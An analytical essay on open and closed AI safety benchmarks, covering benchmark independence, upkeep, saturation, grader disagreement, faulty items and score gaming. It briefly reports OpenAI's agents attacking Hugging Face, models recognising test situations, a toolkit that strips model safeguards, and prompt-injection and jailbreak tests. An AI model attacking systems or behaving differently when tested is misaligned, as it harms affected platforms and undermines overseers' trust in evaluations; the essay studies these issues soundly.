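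Branford and Kraft cite the case of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems that OpenAI paid the research organisation Epoch AI to create. OpenAI and Epoch AI kept their partnership secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model, which it advertised partly on the model's FrontierMath score. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

Publishing a test's design and item categories lets outsiders see what the owner left out, and publishing the items under an open licence lets them add it. The owner still controls the official version. Petri was already open source when Anthropic gave it to Meridian Labs so that it would, in Anthropic's words, "remain independent of any AI lab". Anthropic evidently thought an open licence was not enough to make a test look neutral. Independence depends mostly on who governs and funds a test, so an outside body that keeps its test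 hidden could be more independent than a developer that publishes its own.

The transfer did not remove every tie to Anthropic. In the example commands in Petri's documentation, Anthropic's Claude models both audit and judge a model from its competitor OpenAI. Users can substitute other models, and anyone comparing rival companies' models should try at least one different judge.

### Dangerous test items

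Some safety tests deal with weapons or hacking, and publishing them might help people who want to cause harm. The risk varies greatly between parts of a test. A list of prompts asking for help with a weapon gives an attacker very little useful information, because the prompts contain no instructions. Answer keys and grading rules are more worrying because they may have to describe the correct answer to a dangerous question. A hacking test may also include a working attack.

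FAR.AI's toolkit raises the problem in a different form because it removes a model's safeguards to measure them. Dombrowski and colleagues reply that known techniques already remove these safeguards easily. They hope that showing this clearly will push developers towards stronger protection. As a precedent, they cite AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks on image-recognition systems, which they credit with encouraging better defences.

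The first reply is reasonable but incomplete, because a convenient package can save an attacker time even if every technique in it is public. FAR.AI's announcement contains no estimate of how much time. The comparison with AutoAttack is somewhat reassuring, although tricking an image classifier is much less dangerous than getting help with a biological weapon.

An owner can also publish only part of a test. UK AISI describes its release as "parts of the research stack" and says it shares methods and infrastructure "where we can". The owner of a biology test could publish the categories of harm, the grader's error rates and a few harmless sample questions, then let approved laboratories repeat the full test. Outsiders could not check every item. However, the objection that publishing a test could spread dangerous information applies to only a minority of safety tests, and it is no reason to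 hide prompts about insults or ordinary fraud.

### Who pays for upkeep

A free test brings in no income, so its creators may abandon it. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks for *Between Rigor and Reality*. Four had not updated their benchmarks since publication and had no plans to. One of the four had posted his benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but he never found out whether anyone used it, so he lost his reason to improve it. The fifth estimated an expiry date for each dataset he published and treated the work as a recurring cost.

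Five interviews can't show how common this is, but *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) found a similar pattern in 56 medical benchmarks for language models. The data and code were public for 55 of them, but 45 had no clear maintenance plan and 35 had no public channel for feedback. Maintenance matters because tests contain faults. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports issues in roughly a third of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a capability test for AI agents.

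A sponsor can pay to maintain public tests. UK AISI funded the development and maintenance of Inspect Evals, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy supported the coordination of volunteers, according to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025). Inspect itself had a new release on 26 September 2026, more than two years after its launch. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, announced a larger sum of about $17 million in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), but that money was for developing and running evaluations. Repairing old public tests is less attractive to donors.

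Each kind of sponsor brings its own risk. Governments and foundations can shift their funding to other priorities. AI companies have plenty of money, but taking it weakens the claim to independence. The ARC Prize Foundation (2025), which runs a well-known capability benchmark, accepts donations from AI laboratories and says the donations do not influence its testing or scores. Esposito and Zhang would prefer public institutes, similar to NIST, that the law protects from the companies they test. Li and colleagues suggest a cheaper measure, which is to have a body such as NIST collect information about who uses each benchmark and pass it on to the developers.

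The objection is sound, but it is about money more than licences. The owner of a closed test can also run out of money or lose interest, and then nobody else can see the items, let alone repair them. Someone else at least has the chance to take over an open test.

### A poor definition that sticks

People may adopt a free and convenient test before anyone has worked out what it should measure. Branford and Kraft give the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts for measuring hateful or abusive output. It relies on Perspective API, an online service that scores how toxic a text is. This became the accepted way to measure toxicity even though researchers had found biases in it. The prompts are public, but a company owns Perspective API, which is due to close, so researchers will soon be unable to score new models in the same way.

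Safety is especially hard to define permanently. One developer told Li and colleagues that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on which chatbot answers were harmful. MLCommons openly limited its first safety benchmark to English-speaking users in Western Europe or North America and planned to add other languages later. If a regulator had written that first version into law, the limits could have lasted for years. Yu and colleagues consider current safety benchmarks an "incomplete and unreliable basis" for judging whether a system is safe to deploy, which is a good reason not to make any of them permanent.

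One remedy is to plan for a test's retirement. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes criteria for deciding when people should stop trusting a benchmark for a particular purpose, and advises the bodies that would oversee this. An owner could also state in advance what would make each version obsolete. But the owner of an open test can't switch off an old version to stop people using it, as the owner of a closed test can.

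Openness makes a bad definition easier to challenge, because critics can point to particular items and publish a corrected set. Branford and Kraft reply that anyone proposing a new benchmark still has to explain it in terms of the established one, so the new benchmark is never fully independent of the old definition. They are probably right about the most famous tests. But the same would be true of a famous closed test, and its critics would have much less material to work with.

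### Scores as publicity

A free test also gives companies a cheap way to advertise. One developer whom Li and colleagues interviewed, who had built safety benchmarks himself, said they were often part of a "PR campaign". A bad score has no particular consequences, he noted, while a company can use a good one to claim that its product is fine. Another developer who had built such benchmarks worried that the scores give developers a false sense of safety.

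Governments also like good publicity. When the UK released Inspect, Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible, called it part of "the constant drumbeat of UK leadership on AI safety", as quoted in Computing's *UK AI Safety Institute releases 'Inspect' toolset to evaluate AI models*. Her motive doesn't make the software less useful to its users.

Misleading scores are a more serious problem. Branford and Kraft cite Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who said that the company's results for its Llama 4 models were "fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better numbers.

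An open test can't prevent this, since the developer still chooses which model to test and which scores to announce. But outsiders can run the same test on the model the public gets and publish any difference. With a closed test, they would need the owner's cooperation. Such checks take time and money, so outsiders may never check a product that attracts little interest.

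## Who uses open safety metrics?

Using a public safety test can mean very different things. Researchers may cite the test in their papers. A developer may report a score in a system card, the document that describes a new model's abilities and risks. The developer may also consider the score when deciding whether to release the model. A government or a customer may rely on the score. Citations are the weakest evidence of use, because a paper can cite a test without running it, or cite it only to criticise it.

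### From publication to system card

A survey by Röttger and colleagues, cited by Kaiyom and colleagues, counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. As of March 2024, evaluators had used only 12 of them on leading models. Developers that reported safety results mostly chose a narrow set of tests, which made their models hard to compare, and some scores were for an earlier version of the model. Developers were not required to report the same tests, which reporting standards might change.

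Kaiyom and colleagues built HELM Safety to test models independently of their developers. It runs the same five public tests on every model, whether or not the developer has already run them. Two of the tests are HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests. A third, BBQ, puts different social groups into template stories and checks whether the model picks the stereotyped answer. AnthropicRedTeam reuses 38,961 attacks from earlier attempts to provoke harmful answers, and XSTest uses 450 prompts to check for both needless refusals and harmful help.

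None of the five appears in the two safety scorecards of Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), which covers the model behind the company's chatbot. Meta used many other public tests. The scorecards' 41 rows cover 35 named tests, if a benchmark split into parts or a test listed twice counts once. The table sorts the 35 by who made them and who ran them. A test counts as in-house if Meta wrote, adapted or assembled it, even with a contractor's help. It counts as supplied if Meta names a specialist organisation that developed it. The remaining tests that Meta ran come from published research.

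| Kind of test | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Published research benchmarks, run by Meta | 18 | WMDP (knowledge useful for weapons), Cybench (hacking puzzles), MASK (honesty under pressure) |
| Supplied by specialists, run by Meta | 7 | Virology Capabilities Test, CyScenarioBench (attacks on whole networks) |
| In-house | 8 | Cyber Misuse Chat, StrongREJECT v2 (disallowed requests), a test of flattery |
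| Closed and run by outsiders | 2 | FORTRESS (Scale AI), ART (the security-testing company Gray Swan) |

The Virology Capabilities Test and two related tests could go in either of the first two rows, because they come from a specialist supplier but also have published write-ups. Moving them to the first row would raise its count to 21. The scorecards at the front are Meta's own selection from a longer report, but published tests still make up about half of that selection.

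An outsider could not rerun the original versions of those 18 tests and expect the same numbers, because Meta altered several of them. It cut AgentHarm, a test of whether models carry out harmful tasks with software tools, to the 108 requests that break Meta's own content policy. It also replaced the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a test of whether hidden instructions can hijack a model, with an automated attacker that keeps refining its attempts. These changes are reasonable, and Meta discloses them and ran the altered tests on its rivals' models too. But the resulting scores should be compared only with each other, since the original versions were different tests.

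For five of the 18, outsiders have the questions but not the model Meta tested, so they can't check the results. Meta ran WMDP, Cybench and three other tests of dangerous abilities on a "helpful-only" variant that had never learned to refuse, which the public doesn't get. Using this variant is sensible, since refusals lower a model's score even when it knows the answer. Meta met the same obstacle with a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.8, which refused so often that Meta left it out of its comparison of biology skills.

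Outside the scorecards, Meta also used Petri, an open auditing tool that its competitor Anthropic created. Meta ran 173 scenarios for each model and averaged the results over three auditor models: a Muse Spark variant, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Because Petri is open, Meta could adapt it for a second study by adding its own judge, which gave yes-or-no verdicts based on the company's principles for model behaviour.

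OpenAI made less use of public tests in comparable areas. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results only from the company's own tests for harmful requests, teenage users, images and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Many prompts in these tests resemble difficult conversations from real use. OpenAI used both its own tests and an outside one from Gray Swan for prompt injection (instructions hidden in web pages or files that a model reads). Two companies can't represent the whole industry, but these two differ enough to make any single figure for the use of public benchmarks misleading.

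### Scores in release decisions

Companies can publish a score without acting on it, but Meta's report is unusually clear about how a public score affected its testing. Its procedure for hacking risks starts with Cybench, a public set of 40 puzzles of the kind used in professional hacking contests. A model that does well enough must take harder tests. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9% of the puzzles on a single attempt, up from 65.4% for its predecessor, so it advanced to the harder tests.

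Meta also relied on public tests at the next stage. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce 1,507 known security flaws in real software, and Muse Spark 1.1 reproduced 59.0% of them. On ExploitGym, where the model must turn a known flaw into a working attack, it solved 5 of 869 tasks in the standard two hours. For attacks on whole networks, Meta used CyScenarioBench, which the security company Irregular developed privately. The model completed one of its ten scenarios, once in 20 attempts. Meta concluded that it could not rule out a "high" level of risk before safeguards.

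A public coding test also prompted more work in Meta's assessment of whether humans could lose control of Muse Spark 1.1. The model solved 24 of 42 hard programming tasks at least once, narrowly passing a threshold of one half. Meta therefore tested it further before deciding that it still could not carry out AI research reliably on its own. Meta states that such thresholds "inform, but do not by themselves determine" the assessment.

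The release also depended on whether the safeguards worked. Meta began with private sets of hacking requests, then ran three public benchmarks to see whether the results carried over. With all safeguards on, attacks succeeded 2.8% of the time on the private Cyber Misuse Chat and between 4.6% and 12.0% of the time in long conversations on the public tests. The attacks and requests differed, so the gap doesn't prove that Meta's own test was easy, but it does show the value of also running someone else's test. Outsiders can't review the whole decision because Meta keeps some of its safeguards secret for fear that disclosure would weaken them.

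After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company introduced "blocking" alignment evaluations. Astra models must pass these before OpenAI makes them widely available to its own staff as coding agents. OpenAI mentions no public benchmark in its description of this rule.

### What test-makers and practitioners report

System cards show what companies publish, but not what their staff rely on in their daily work. Li and colleagues interviewed five benchmark developers between November 2025 and January 2026, and some of them described that work. Four of the developers worked in industry and one in academia, and their tests covered subjects such as mental health, bias and toxic language.

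The interviewees said their tests were meant to measure progress, guide improvement and compare companies, which are much the same uses that supporters of free release describe. One added that a public test could hold developers to account in a way the developers don't control. But the interviewees often did not know whether anyone used their tests for these purposes, or at all. This was true even of the two who had adapted or tried out their tests with clients.

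The industry participants did not mention published benchmarks when they described their own safety work. They relied on attacks by testers, records of what users typed, and user complaints and ratings. One contrasted static tests in journals and conferences with an internal system that "constantly adapts". Li and colleagues argue that internal tests can also fit a product's users. One participant pointed out that the stereotypes a Western test covers may not be the ones that matter elsewhere, so a company with users in India has a good reason to write its own test items.

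Li and colleagues found the five benchmark developers through professional contacts and social media, so they were not a random sample. Even if they had been, and all five agreed on something, the 95% interval for the share of all developers who agree would extend down to about 48%. People may also describe their work more favourably than it deserves. The interviews can establish that these situations occur, and why.

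*More than Marketing?*, a 2025 study by Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, looked at people who use benchmarks at work or decide not to. According to Li and colleagues, they generally knew the weaknesses of benchmarks and often considered them insufficient for making decisions. Many built internal tools that they thought were more relevant, but rarely shared them. This makes the findings of the five interviews more credible, because people with a different role gave a similar account. But the study covered AI benchmarks in general, so its results may not apply equally to safety tests.

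The interviews seem to conflict with Meta's scorecards, where published tests are the largest group. Different subjects may partly explain this. Meta used public tests heavily for hacking, dangerous science and the behaviour of software agents. It used its own tests for general disallowed requests and flattery, which are closer to the interviewees' field. System cards also serve a different purpose. Readers are likely to compare them with competitors' cards, so a test that competitors also report is useful there even if the company's engineers learn more from their own logs.

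### Governments and buyers

Governments have adopted some public tests. The US and UK AI safety institutes used LAB-Bench, a published set of biology tasks, in a 2024 pre-release test. Meta later followed their method by letting its model use the programming language Python on the benchmark's questions about DNA sequences.

Government testing does not always help the public choose between products. Kaiyom and colleagues complained in 2024 that the UK institute had published results for five language models without naming them. The scores may have informed officials, but a hospital or school could not use them to choose a model.

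Evidence about buyers is weaker still. Two of the five developers whom Li and colleagues interviewed had worked on their tests with clients, which shows some commercial interest but not that any client chose or rejected a product because of a score. CAISI notes in its guidance that procurement staff read benchmark results, but this doesn't show that they rely on them. One interviewee suggested that benchmarks could make government regulations measurable, a use that Li and colleagues describe as speculative.

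### Why popular tests stop separating models

A test can also stop being useful because too many models do well on it. HarmBench was the hardest of HELM Safety's five tests in 2024 and clearly separated the models. In a comparison of nine models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.981 and Mistral's Mixtral scored 0.451. Stanford AIMS Lab now marks HarmBench as saturated, along with SimpleSafetyTests.

The Stanford database's own analysis of HarmBench helps to explain what saturation does to a score. It uses the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing, in which the probability p of a safe answer depends on how safe the model is (θ) and how difficult the request is (z):

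p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

Suppose that all 400 requests are equally difficult and a developer raises a model's θ by 0.7. If the model gave safe answers to 50% of the requests before, it now does so for about 67%, a gain of 67 safe answers. If it started at 98%, it rises to 99%, a gain of only four. A difference that small could easily be chance. It is also probably smaller than the number of grading mistakes, since a grader that wrongly flags 2% of safe answers would flag about eight. The formula gives no finite θ for a model that gets the same verdict on every request, as one of the 81 models in the database did.

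A benchmark stops distinguishing between models sooner when many developers use it. The interviewees listed "hill-climbing", in which developers repeatedly adjust a model to raise its score, among the intended uses of a benchmark. Each failure that developers fix removes an item that used to tell models apart. Eventually, one interviewee said, "all the models converge on performing very, very well". The score is the same whether the fixes made a model safer in general or only taught it to handle those prompts.

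A high score on a saturated test is weak evidence of how safely a model will behave under harder conditions. On plain HarmBench requests in 2024, Claude 3 Haiku scored higher for safety than GPT-4o mini, 0.913 to 0.849. When Kaiyom and colleagues added machine-generated attack strings, Haiku fell to 0.625 and GPT-4o mini only to 0.765. Anyone who chose Haiku based on the first scores would have chosen the model more vulnerable to these attacks.

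Saturated tests still have some uses. Failing a very easy safety test is alarming, however many other models pass it. In 2024, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo both complied with a request to write an email persuading strangers to send money, although they refused every other request in SimpleSafetyTests. On tests of dangerous abilities, a low score is the reassuring one. GPT-5.5 solves all of Cybench and Claude Opus 4.8 solves 95%, so the test no longer ranks the strongest models. Meta can still use it to decide which models need a closer look, so it treats Cybench as a screening test rather than a headline result.

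A very large test can also separate models that score near the top. OpenAI reports that resistance to hidden instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, which means the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Measuring a rate that low takes thousands of attempts, because a model that fails 0.21% of the time would be expected to fail less than once in 400 attempts.

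The more common remedy for a saturated test is to write harder items. OpenAI dropped two of its prompt-injection tests because recent models had saturated them. For the same reason, it had earlier introduced a new set of harmful requests, built around cases that its existing models handled badly. This restores room for improvement, but it favours the next model in any comparison because the items were chosen only for the old models' failures.

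Makers of public tests find it harder to keep them up to date. An interviewee who worked on mental health told Li and colleagues that an update would need new data, which was difficult to get in his field. A company with a popular chatbot collects difficult conversations every day, but it may have good reasons not to publish them, including its users' privacy. When a public test stops being useful, the most up-to-date replacement may therefore be one that only the chatbot's developer can run.

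## Does publication lead to better review?

Supporters of public AI safety tests argue that people will correct open metrics because anyone can inspect them, much as open-source programmers say that every bug is easy to find if enough people read the code. This works only if someone does inspect the test and can see the part that contains the mistake. A short description of the method is enough to reveal some mistakes, but reviewers can find others only if they have scores for dozens of models, the individual answers, or the test items.

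### What a description can reveal

A reader can find many faults in a benchmark's design from the paper describing it alone. The review of 210 safety benchmarks by Yu and colleagues mostly recorded features that can be checked this way, such as whether a test uses fixed prompts or names the risks it leaves out.

They searched the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, along with a preprint library, for titles or abstracts that contained "benchmark" and a word such as "safety", "bias" or "privacy". After discarding irrelevant papers by hand, they coded the benchmarks in batches until they found no new patterns, at about 160, and continued to 210 to make sure. One author coded each benchmark, another checked the result, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

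| What the benchmarks do | Number out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Use a fixed set of data | 186 (89%) |
| Test only familiar risks, with triggers chosen in advance | 170 (81%) |
| Test single exchanges, with no follow-up | 143 (68%) |
| Base their definitions or measures on an outside framework, such as a regulation | 79 (38%) |
| State which risks they do not cover | 72 (34%) |
| Distinguish degrees of harm | 36 (17%) |
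| Justify those degrees from research, standards or policies | 14 (7%) |

Nearly all the benchmarks (198) acknowledged some uncertainty in their results, but usually only in a disclaimer. Just two searched for unforeseen kinds of failure.

These percentages describe the 210 benchmarks and may not hold for safety benchmarks in general. Stopping when no new patterns appear is a good way to find the kinds of fault that exist, but a random sample would better show how common each one is. Some of the coding also depends on judgement, for example about which risks count as familiar. In describing the coding, Yu and colleagues give no figure for how often two coders agreed, although they ask benchmark makers to report this.

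The request is one of 37 items in a checklist they propose for anyone designing a safety benchmark. Other items include giving confidence intervals, recording the exact version of the grader, and stating whose values decide what counts as harm. They tried the checklist on AIR-Bench 2024, a test whose risk categories come from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. The benchmark fully met 7 items, partly met 15 and missed 15. Its shortcomings included reporting refusal rates without confidence intervals and never testing a conversation longer than one exchange.

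A benchmark could satisfy all 37 checklist items and still contain many wrong answer keys, because the checklist covers design and reporting. Reviewers need more than a description of the benchmark to find these errors.

### What scores from many models add

Scores for each category of risk let outsiders work out things that the benchmark's owner did not. On AIR-Bench 2024, GPT-4o refused 50.0% of requests for sexual content and 48.9% of those involving violence or extremism. Yu and colleagues multiplied each failure rate by how often the subject comes up in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Those frequencies were 5.93% for sexual content and 0.79% for violence or extremism. The estimated rate of harmful answers is about 3.0% for sexual content (0.500 × 5.93%) and about 0.4% for violence or extremism (0.511 × 0.79%).

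This estimate is rough, because WildChat's users may not be typical and real requests may be easier or harder to refuse than the test prompts, but a single overall score would not have been enough to produce it.

Scores for many models can also show whether a safety test measures anything besides general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked this for a range of popular tests in *Safetywashing*, whose title refers to presenting capability improvements as safety progress. If a safety score rises whenever a model gets smarter, a developer can advertise a bigger model as a safer one without doing any safety work.

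They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests of subjects such as maths, medicine and logic. They put every test on the same scale, then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum of test scores on which the models differ most. This sum captured 70.8% of the variation between the models and became each model's capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by their score on each safety test, where higher scores mean safer models, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched.

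They used Spearman's correlation, which for n models without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose that five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. A value of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

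Scores on several well-known safety tests correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests knowledge of moral norms, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. More capable models tended to do worse on tests of sycophancy, which is repeating whatever answer the user prefers, with a correlation of −0.67.

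BBQ, the stereotype test in HELM Safety, has some questions with enough information to answer them and others without. The correlation was 0.77 for the answerable questions but −0.37 for the others. Ren and colleagues say that BBQ's creators intended the answerable questions as a comparison, but that Google DeepMind reported results on them as a measure of safety.

A test whose scores correlate highly with capability may still measure something relevant to safety. A medical chatbot that believes fewer falsehoods is safer, and companies that can afford to build strong models can also afford more safety training. The high correlation means only that the score adds little information beyond capability. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low, but with 26 models the 95% confidence interval around 0.40 runs from roughly 0 to 0.7. Their results are convincing for TruthfulQA but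 much less so for tests near the cut-off.

The models in that analysis are now old, and later work suggests that the result depends heavily on which models are included. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.45 between capability and a misalignment score for 21 models. The correlation shrank to −0.16 when 19 newer models were added, and was only 0.07 among the newer models alone. Models from different developers differed in safety even when they had similar scores on tests of general knowledge and science. This suggests that developers' choices affect safety scores in ways that capability doesn't explain, at least on the tests used there.

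The scoring rule also affects how closely safety results track general capability. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested eight AI agents that operate phones and found that general capability had a correlation of 0.906 with one measure of their safety and 0.239 with another. Eight agents are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference is large enough that a developer could choose the measure that suits its product. Ren and colleagues had found a similar difference in tests of whether models' confidence is well calibrated, where one common measure had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy and another only 0.201.

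None of these comparisons required the researchers to read the test items. If the owner of a secret test published its scores for several dozen models, outsiders could make the same comparisons.

### Grading the same answers twice

With every model's result on every item, a reviewer can look for items that behave strangely. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) analyses item-level results from six safety benchmarks. It uses a standard extension of the Rasch model that gives each item a second number, its discrimination (a):

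p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − z)))

Suppose one model's safety, θ, is one point above the item's difficulty, z, and another's is one point below. If a is 1, they answer safely 73% and 27% of the time, so the item separates them well. If a is 0.1, the figures are 52% and 48%, and the item is nearly useless. If a is negative, the safer model fails more often. The paper uses the formula to make tests shorter, but a reviewer could also use it to find suspicious items, since a negative a may mean that the answer key or the grader is wrong.

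Reviewers can regrade models' answers if they have access to them. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected more than 7 million answers from 21 open-weight models on four public tests. Two language models from different developers, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, then labelled every answer as a refusal, safe help or unsafe help.

The two graders' estimates of how often each model refused harmless requests had a correlation of 0.990, but their estimates of how often each model gave harmful help had a correlation of only 0.356. ToxiGen, a test built around hate speech, has 125,672 toxic prompts. The Llama grader marked Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 0.11% of them as harmful (about 140 answers), while the Qwen grader marked 1.12% (about 1,400).

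Most of the disagreement was over answers that gave some help along with a warning, or gave it indirectly. Whether these count as harmful depends on how strictly harm is defined, so neither figure is simply a mistake. The lower figure for a Llama model came from the Llama grader. Graders could give lower harm ratings to models from their own family because they learned similar standards, but one case is not enough to show this.

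On all the ToxiGen answers, the two graders had a Cohen's kappa of 0.83. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and most researchers would consider 0.83 very good. It can be that high even when one grader's harmful rate is ten times the other's, because the vast majority of answers are easy to classify. A high kappa is therefore weak evidence about the rare answers that matter most, though benchmark makers often cite one as proof that their grader works. They should report agreement on the harmful answers separately.

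Al Hasan and Biswas's main finding is that models that refuse more harmless requests are no less likely to help with harmful ones (correlation −0.032). With only 21 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible. The analysis also relies on the Llama grader's judgments of harmful help, on which the graders disagreed. Because Al Hasan and Biswas have published a replication package, others can repeat the analysis with a third grader or ask people to label the disputed answers.

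### Finding faulty items

The most detailed recent audits of published test items cover programming tests, which measure capability, not safety. In SWE-bench, which Princeton researchers and others released in 2023, a model receives a description of a problem in real software and has to change the code to fix it. Automatic tests that the model can't see then check whether the change works. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

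The new set still contained many faulty problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the automatic tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

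Nobody could have found these faults from a description of the method. The design sounds excellent, since each problem comes from a real software fix and a solution passes if the project's own tests pass. To find the faults, the engineers had to compare the wording of each problem with the code of its tests. Publishing the items was not enough, since thousands of people could have read them in the 18 months before OpenAI reported the faults. OpenAI began to suspect the test when scores rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

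OpenAI at first recommended a newer test, Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice after a second audit. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI reports that an automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents that could run the code and study models' failed attempts then examined the flagged tasks under a researcher's supervision and found 200 broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately and counted 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

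The first audit examined only problems that a strong model kept failing, so it was likely to find tests that reject good solutions and miss tests that accept bad ones. The second audit also looked for tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers considered this the most common fault in 9.4% of all the public tasks, while the agents considered it so in 4.1%.

This difference would matter even more for a safety benchmark, where undeserved passes are the dangerous mistakes. A developer has good reason to investigate an undeserved failure, but much less reason to question an undeserved pass. Reviewers of safety tests should therefore check a random sample of passes as well as the suspicious failures. If they check 100 passes and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all passes are wrong.

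### How long the errors lasted

FrontierMath, the mathematics test whose funding by OpenAI caused a dispute, serves as a comparison because its owner, Epoch AI, keeps most of the problems private. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

| Test | Access | Problems with errors | Who reported or corrected them | Time since release |
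|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Public | 82 of the 138 audited, so at least 16% of all 500 | OpenAI, which selected the problems | 18 months |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 public tasks, others private | 27% or 34% of the public tasks | OpenAI, an outsider | At least 8 months |
| FrontierMath | Mostly private | 42% | Epoch AI, the owner | About 19 months, or 11 for the hardest tier |

These times end when the errors were published, and the organisations may have known about some of them earlier. The figure for SWE-bench Pro is a minimum because OpenAI describes eight months of progress on the test but does not give a date for the audit.

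The table can't show whether openness leads to faster or better correction. All three tests measure capability, and their samples were chosen differently. OpenAI audited problems that its model failed in one test and tasks that a filter had flagged in another, while Epoch AI's figure covers the whole of the third. "Error" may also mean different things across the tests, since a mathematics problem can contain a mistake and still be answerable. The tests also differ in subject, age and how people wrote them. Even if one test had clearly come out ahead, any of these differences could explain it.

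Publication let OpenAI audit SWE-bench Pro, a test that belonged to another company, report that about 30% of it was broken, and give examples that others could check. OpenAI did not audit the private tasks. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already found a different problem and dropped the test from its rankings after noticing that some models copied solutions from the software projects' records, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

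Such reviews are expensive, however. The engineers' part of the SWE-bench Pro audit alone required 1,430 judgements, five for each of the 286 flagged tasks. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the result, because tests that reject correct solutions make its models look worse. Few safety benchmarks have a reader with so much money and such a strong reason to check every item. AI agents may make such reviews cheaper, and OpenAI says they already help find faults that were previously impractical for people to look for on this scale.

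After finding the errors in the public tests, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, but didn't repair either one. Epoch AI, by contrast, issued a corrected version of its restricted test. Someone else could still fix the public tests, but OpenAI says it will invest in privately written benchmarks, partly because material from public sources easily ends up in models' training data.

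## How are open metrics gamed?

A model's safety score can rise more than its safety does in several ways, including when test items leak into its training data. People call this gaming, although some of it is unintentional. Hiding the test items prevents the kinds of gaming that require public items, but other kinds still work.

| Way of raising the score | Needs public items? | How it can affect a hidden test |
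|---|---|---|
| Accidental contamination | Usually | Items can leak when evaluators send them to a developer's servers |
| Training on the items | Yes, unless someone leaks them | Only after a leak |
| Training on their style | No | A few sample items or a description of the format may be enough |
| Tuning to a known grader | No | The developer needs only the grader or its rules |
| Choosing which scores to report | No | The developer needs only a say in what gets published |
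| Evaluation awareness | No | A model can recognise an artificial situation it has never seen before |

### Accidental contamination

Developers train language models on huge collections of web pages, and a popular benchmark appears on many of them. People paste its items into papers, code repositories and forum posts, and translate them into other languages. A developer can remove exact copies from the training data, but paraphrases and translations are harder to find. According to Kili Technology's *What Meta's Muse Spark Report Reveals About LLM Benchmarks*, a 2024 review called *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* counted about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks that had leaked to closed models. (The company sells private tests, so worries about contamination are good for its business.)

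Seeing harmful prompts in training does not by itself teach a model to refuse them, which is nearly always the right response. Unlike leaked maths problems, which often come with answers, a list of harmful prompts does not include responses to learn from. A model's score is more likely to rise if the training data also contains good responses to those prompts. Publishing transcripts lets outsiders recheck a grader, but it can also make contamination worse by supplying those responses.

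Suppose a model answers safely on 94% of fresh prompts and on 99.5% of prompts it saw in training. If its training data contained 30% of a public test, its expected score is

0.30 × 99.5% + 0.70 × 94% = 95.65%

An uncontaminated rival gives unsafe answers to 5% of all prompts. The contaminated model gives unsafe answers to 6% of fresh prompts but still ranks first on the test. It overtakes the rival once its training data contains more than about 18% of the test.

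An evaluator could not detect this from the scores alone. On a test with 500 prompts, the two models would give about 22 and 25 unsafe answers, a difference that could easily be chance. Even with fresh prompts, an evaluator would need about 4,000 per model for a gap between 94% and 95% to be statistically significant. The contamination is much easier to see if someone knows which prompts leaked, because the contaminated model would give about one unsafe answer to the 150 leaked prompts and 21 to the other 350.

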